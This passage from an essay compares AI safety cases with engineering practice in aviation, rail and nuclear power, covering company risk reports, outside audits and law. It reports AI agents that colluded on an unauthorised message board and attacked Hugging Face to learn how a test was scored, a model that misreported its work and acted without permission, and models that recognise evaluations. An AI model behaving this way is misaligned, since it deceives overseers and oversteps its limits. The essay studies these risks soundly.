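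Their most important complaint is that much of the AI work starts too late, with the decision to release a finished model, so the argument is that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it. In aerospace, engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because they reduced its hazards throughout the design, and tests are only one part of that argument. The equivalent for a language model would include decisions about what to leave out of the training data, how to train the model, and whether to use a new design whose reasoning is harder to follow. Safety engineers have recommended starting this early for decades, though the surveys suggest that they often don't manage it themselves.

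The comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer who moves a fuel pipe away from a hot duct knows which hazard she has removed, whereas an AI developer who changes the training data can't predict the effect nearly as well and has to test for it. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI will need new techniques and that many of the older quantitative methods may not transfer.

They also find technical problems. One published template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear when a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, starts to count as a hazard.

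Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators review risk cases alongside safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave wanted "Risk Case" as a new name for the safety case, whereas Clymer's group wanted a second document arguing that the system is dangerous. The ministry's decision about the name is not a good reason to reject this second document, which could help against the confirmation bias that worries Leveson.

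Feakins and colleagues give their own example in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazards under it, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Each hazard has controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research, not from a particular model, so the example shows how a case is structured but doesn't test whether anyone could complete one.

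The criticism fits the 2024 proposals better than Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic's argument covers the training process, its internal use of models and monitoring after release, and the company has to update it regularly. But the report describes models that already exist, so it can't replace a preliminary safety case, which Anthropic would have to write before training begins.

### Who reviews the reports

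Anthropic's experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what to do about the models. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The August report includes a review of the misalignment argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may catch mistakes but is not independent of the system under assessment.

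The policy requires an outside review only when both the models can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Anthropic has sought outside reviews when it was not required to, mostly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in some of its reviews. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the February text and then a revised text that Anthropic sent in March, and expected the public version to reflect the revisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*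 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

Thresholds for automated research are hard to define. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's main threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. If progress is normally equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the overall rate has to rise. Suppose other sources of progress slow to a threefold increase and AI contributes another threefold. The total is still ninefold, so this test isn't met, even though AI accounts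 for half of the progress.

The terms of review have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the assessment, done for METR, as relatively lightweight because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

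Their review came out 67 days after the risk report, and METR's review of the section on research came out 83 days after it. These reviews could affect only later decisions, whereas a railway assessor's objections can delay a signalling system. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing outside reviews before its board and trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

### Proposals for outside auditing

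Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to check AI companies' claims about safety and security using confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, because harm can come from poor security or from models that only employees use. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
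|---|---|---|
| 1 | More reliance on the company's information, and a focus on particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and checks on a fuller range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
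| 4 | Enough checks to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. This resembles a dynamic assurance case and would face the same difficulty of deciding which changes matter.

Brundage and colleagues also want companies to disclose financial links with auditors, and researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them. These precautions are sensible, given the paid consultants and unread reports in the Nimrod case. However, several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the field growing.

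There has been some progress since January. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outside organisation wrote this assessment, rather than commenting on a company's own. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

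In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes turning some of this into law. His outline includes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development.

Auditors can also check the wrong thing. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. Like the military audits that Haddon-Cave criticised, this review could pass a bad argument if the company had completed every required step.

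### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how to comply. A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main documentation duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

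| | European code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A safety and security framework | A published framework for catastrophic risk |
| Document for each model | A report to the EU's AI Office | A public report |
| Reasoning | Why the risks are acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail | A summary of the risk assessments |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | The company must disclose how far it used them |
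| Revision | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; sooner if the reasoning no longer holds | A yearly review of the framework, with significant changes published within 30 days |

The European code comes closer to requiring a safety case, because a company has to justify its decision to release a model and identify the conditions that would undermine the justification. California's law mainly requires disclosure, including about models used inside the company. A developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

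A company's best-known safety policy may not be the one the law enforces. Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in that policy doesn't necessarily break California law. Neither California nor the European Union requires a regulator to accept a developer's safety argument before the developer releases a model.

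## What does other industries' experience predict for AI companies?

What engineers do in the car, rail and defence sectors supports five predictions about the safety documents of AI companies. Events in 2026 have already tested most of them. Since it is easy to adjust a prediction to fit what has already happened, the table includes evidence that would count against each one:

| Prediction | Why it should happen | What would count against it |
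|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements will decide what the documents contain | A missing section can block approval, while a weak argument often doesn't | Companies keep publishing reasoning that no law asks for |
| Companies will write the case to support a release they have already planned | The model is finished, and customers are waiting for it | Companies set criteria in advance and regularly hold back models that miss them |
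| Review will be mainly internal and will rely on judgement, not calculation | Insiders have the access and the knowledge, and calculated confidence is unreliable | Outsiders see the evidence before release and can delay it |
| The argument will lag behind new models | Revising an argument is slow, and a launch can go ahead without it | A revised argument comes out with each major model |
| Cost will push companies towards templates and AI-written cases | Experts are scarce and much of the text is repetitive | Staff keep writing each argument afresh as the number of models grows |

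### Will the law decide the content?

In 2008, before ISO 26262 existed, engineers at Swedish carmakers saw many reasons to write a safety case. By 2024, practitioners in various industries named compliance as one of their main motives. The two groups were small and answered different questions, so this is only moderate evidence that compliance displaces other motives once a rule exists.

AI companies are now roughly where those carmakers were in 2008, having begun to write safety documents before any law required them. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at the company. Anthropic's August risk report contains far more reasoning than the summary that California requires. So far, the first prediction looks wrong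 for at least one company, but the laws are very new.

Compliance could also improve the documents, because even a company that does the minimum under Europe's code of practice has to write some kind of argument. If the prediction is right, companies will gradually drop whatever neither Europe nor California asks for.

American companies face little pressure from Washington to do more. Around the start of October, AI executives signed a safety pledge that TechCrunch called hastily written and non-binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

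### The model that OpenAI shelved

Other industries provide good evidence that engineers write safety cases late. The evidence that they start from a fixed conclusion is more anecdotal. The best-documented example is the Nimrod aircraft, which everyone assumed was "safe anyway".

OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned counts against the second prediction. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

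The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something its customers would have wanted. Its tests could therefore stop a launch, unlike the safety activities Rae and Alexander criticise for being unable to reveal a problem whatever the result.

One cancellation shows that companies don't always go ahead, but they may still do so nearly every time. Zeff called it a rare case. OpenAI lost less by cancelling than it might have, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). OpenAI also had reason to fear another scandal after a summer of reports about AI agents (models that carry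 out tasks by themselves) attacking outside systems.

OpenAI shelved its newest model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It isn't clear whether a written safety argument had anything to do with the decision, since a manager can cancel a launch over a bad test result without one. Outsiders would learn much more if they knew when OpenAI had set the bar and whether every model it did release had met it. If a company publishes its criteria before testing, it can't quietly relax them when a popular model falls short.

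OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This may be better evidence against the prediction than the cancelled launch, because a company that stops during training acts before it has a finished product to defend.

### The resignation of David Robinson

On 3 October, five days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". In his view, the company works by trial and error, releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment". Robinson argued that it guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable.

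Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of "making airplanes fly safely" or of running nuclear reactors. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his summary of the problem: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

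OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said OpenAI was making its research and testing environments more secure, training models to do tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its monitoring to detect worrying behaviour earlier in training.

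The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports Pusateri's claim that the company holds models back. But his statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, doesn't address Robinson's complaints about staffing and haste. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He has hired a PR firm, though he says the decision to speak out was his alone, and other employees might describe the culture differently. But he is a good witness on this point because he led the writing of the reports. People with no time to consider big changes are likely to write a safety argument late, update it slowly and copy what they can from the last one, in line with the second, fourth and fifth predictions.

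Hiring safety engineers from aviation would bring in the methods, but not necessarily the culture Robinson wants. A company with a long history of designing aircraft produced the Nimrod safety case for an air force with decades of experience. Robinson concluded that the stronger incentives have to come "from outside the company".

### Who reviews, and when?

The evidence is strong that reviewers will rely on judgement, because practitioners in other industries rarely calculate confidence and have good reasons not to. AI companies measure a great deal, but Anthropic rates its overall risk in words, as "low" or "very low". This part of the prediction would be wrong if a company published a probability of catastrophe and used it to decide on a release.

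The other half of the prediction, that review will be internal, is less certain. Railways have outside assessors because their standards require independence, but the Nimrod's adviser signed off the work without reading the reports. These industries' experience suggests that companies will keep review internal unless somebody requires otherwise, and that a requirement alone doesn't ensure good outside review.

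In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

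METR examined what the agents did and how they reasoned, so its investigation went well beyond commenting on a company's own report. A safety case for the test would have included the claim that the agents couldn't communicate, and the message board METR found shows that they could.

However, METR investigated after the damage was done, as the RAIB did on the Cambrian line, rather than reviewing an argument before anyone relied on it. METR also lacks the RAIB's legal powers and depends on what a company agrees to show it. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. They also found that most outside assessments use only public information, which rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

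Outside review of AI companies is therefore growing faster than the third prediction suggests, but the reviewers still have little power. If an outside reviewer's objection delayed a launch, that would be much stronger evidence against the prediction than another published report.

A safety case that covers only the decision to release a model would also not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". A safety case for that goal would have to be ready before the tests begin.

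### One company's releases and updates

There is moderately good evidence from other industries that safety cases are not kept up to date as the system changes. It includes the survey by de la Vara and colleagues and the Nimrod safety case, which did not cover a ruptured duct.

Anthropic is the easiest AI company to check, because it publishes a full argument and dates it. This count covers its main models in 2026 and leaves out smaller ones such as Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5:

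| When | Main model | Where Anthropic assessed the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage report on this model; first full risk report the same month |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Risk update on this model |
| By mid-July | Claude Mythos 5 | Second full risk report, published in August |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | System card |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model | System card; risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour rated "low" |

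Anthropic introduced five main models and published two full risk reports, along with separate reports on two of the models. It also tested and assessed the later models, so its evidence kept up with its releases, but the full argument fell behind. The August report describes the models as they stood on 15 July. On 5 December, 143 days later, a reader checking whether the report's eight claims about misalignment still held would have had to work it out from the system cards of two newer models.

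Anthropic kept to its own schedule of a new report every three to six months. But such a schedule suits a signalling system better than a language model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and its surrounding software, and people change how they use it. If a company released models at the rate OpenAI did in September, an argument could predate several models before its first revision was due.

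Encouragingly, the August report changed Anthropic's risk rating from February's. The fourth prediction would be wrong if Anthropic began publishing, on the day of each launch, a list of which of the eight claims had changed and why.

### Templates, money and time

The fifth prediction has the weakest evidence. Nobody has reliably measured what a safety case costs or how much time a template saves. Engineers have also been slow to adopt tools meant to reduce the work, which suggests that high costs don't necessarily lead to automation.

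Money may not be the main constraint for AI companies. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, according to Bot Mutiny. The first Nimrod safety case cost about as much in total as one day of this review, ignoring inflation. A company with such a budget can pay people to write an argument, but it may not be able to find enough of them or give them enough time. If templates and AI-written cases become common, it will probably be because companies are in a hurry.

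Britain's AI Security Institute has published templates for safety arguments, and Clymer's group has made a related proposal to turn good safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would remove the main advantage of a safety case, which is that it fits a particular system in a particular setting. Their worry is reasonable, though fixed standards would also make it harder for a company to choose whichever argument suits its results.

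Anthropic's experts still draft its risk reports, and Claude has so far been one of the reviewers. Having Claude write the first draft would be a small step. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever possible, and suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive for the auditors to see directly.

An AI-written case has a weakness when the model that writes it is also the system it covers, or a closely related one. A model that has learned to hide a flaw from its testers may also leave that flaw out of the argument. A company could reduce this danger by having people choose the claims and check the evidence, and using the model only to find records and draft text, but it would save less time.

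### Models that recognise tests

The most important difference between AI models and the systems for which engineers developed safety cases may be that AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A car's brakes, for example, can't distinguish a child from a dummy on a test track.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and said that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Robinson gave the same warning about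 models in general.

A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, just as a shop assistant who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper may be honest with every customer. But the company can no longer treat good behaviour in a test as a fair sample of the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a company runs 3 million automated trials of a model and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such behaviour is below about 1 in a million. But if the model shows signs of suspecting a test in 96 per cent of the trials and the company discards those, only 120,000 remain, and the limit rises to about 25 in a million. Even that may be too optimistic, because the model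 may have recognised some of the remaining tests without showing it.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for an AI company is to monitor its model in real use and build tests from real tasks. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately and could have explained it, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it.

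A safety case therefore needs an extra claim, backed by its own evidence, that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Without this claim, dozens of good test results may show only that the model behaves well when it detects signs that it is being watched.

### What AI developers lack, and what they can repeat

Railway engineers inherited standards from people who had investigated a century of accidents, and when an assessor asks whether a signalling computer meets its integrity level, everyone knows what that level is. AI developers have no such tradition and haven't agreed on what they are trying to show. Robinson called the industry's measures of how well models match human values "coarse", and Japan Today reports his view that the industry has not even managed to define alignment.

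AI models also have short operating records. The Nimrod flew for decades, though its record was less reassuring than it seemed, whereas Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared about four months after Anthropic assessed Mythos 5. Heavy use partly makes up for this. Anthropic's outside contractors alone had 133 million conversations with its models in about a year, which can reveal common faults quickly. These conversations reveal much less about how a model behaves in rare, high-stakes situations, such as when it has a chance to sabotage the training of its successor.

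AI companies can regenerate much of their evidence automatically, which is a big advantage over other industries. After changing a model, they can run thousands of tests overnight and compare the results with those for the old version, whereas a carmaker that changes a camera has to have someone take the car back to the track. This makes the fourth prediction less certain to come true for AI than it was for aircraft.

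Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors could examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at intervals, review the company again after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor settings and model behaviour continuously. Continuous monitoring might have caught the setting that left Anthropic's bioweapon filters off for its contractors, since software can check a setting every hour.

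Automation doesn't help as much with judgement. Someone still has to decide whether an unusual answer matters and whether the tests cover the right dangers. Companies are also likely to tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they run every night, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

### Is there enough time for a strong case?

Some AI researchers doubt that companies could produce a really convincing safety case even if they tried. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that companies probably won't make such cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. A high-assurance case, as he uses the term, is a thorough argument that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. He also worries that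 writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this is what a safety case is for. In their field, engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and a document that merely confirms a decision counts as paper safety. They think Greenblatt is repeating, perhaps unknowingly, an old criticism from within safety engineering.

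Feakins and colleagues also answer Bowen and colleagues, who wrote that under a 1997 British defence standard evaluators need only confirm a single compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". They point out that the Ministry of Defence expects people to manage safety until the equipment leaves service. They are right about the rules, but in practice people often stopped sooner, so Bowen and colleagues describe what happened on the Nimrod more accurately than what the ministry prescribes.

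Neither reply deals with Greenblatt's point about time. If each model needed about 50 person-years of assessment, as the Darlington nuclear plant's software did, an AI company that released a model every two months would need 300 people working at once, but much of this work can't be done in parallel. A language model is also far harder to understand than Darlington's software was.

A weaker case may still be worth writing, because a company that tries and fails to argue that its model is safe learns something it would not have learned from good test results. Anthropic's August report falls far short of high assurance, but readers can use it to find the weak points in the argument. The value of finding them depends on what the company does next, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop unilaterally.

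The timelines are also partly the companies' own choice. Constantin reports that Amodei has called for the industry to slow down and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed the plan. With six months between models instead of two, 50 person-years of assessment would take 100 people instead of 300. That is still an enormous effort, and it wouldn't solve the problem of test recognition, but the engineers would have time to act on what they found.
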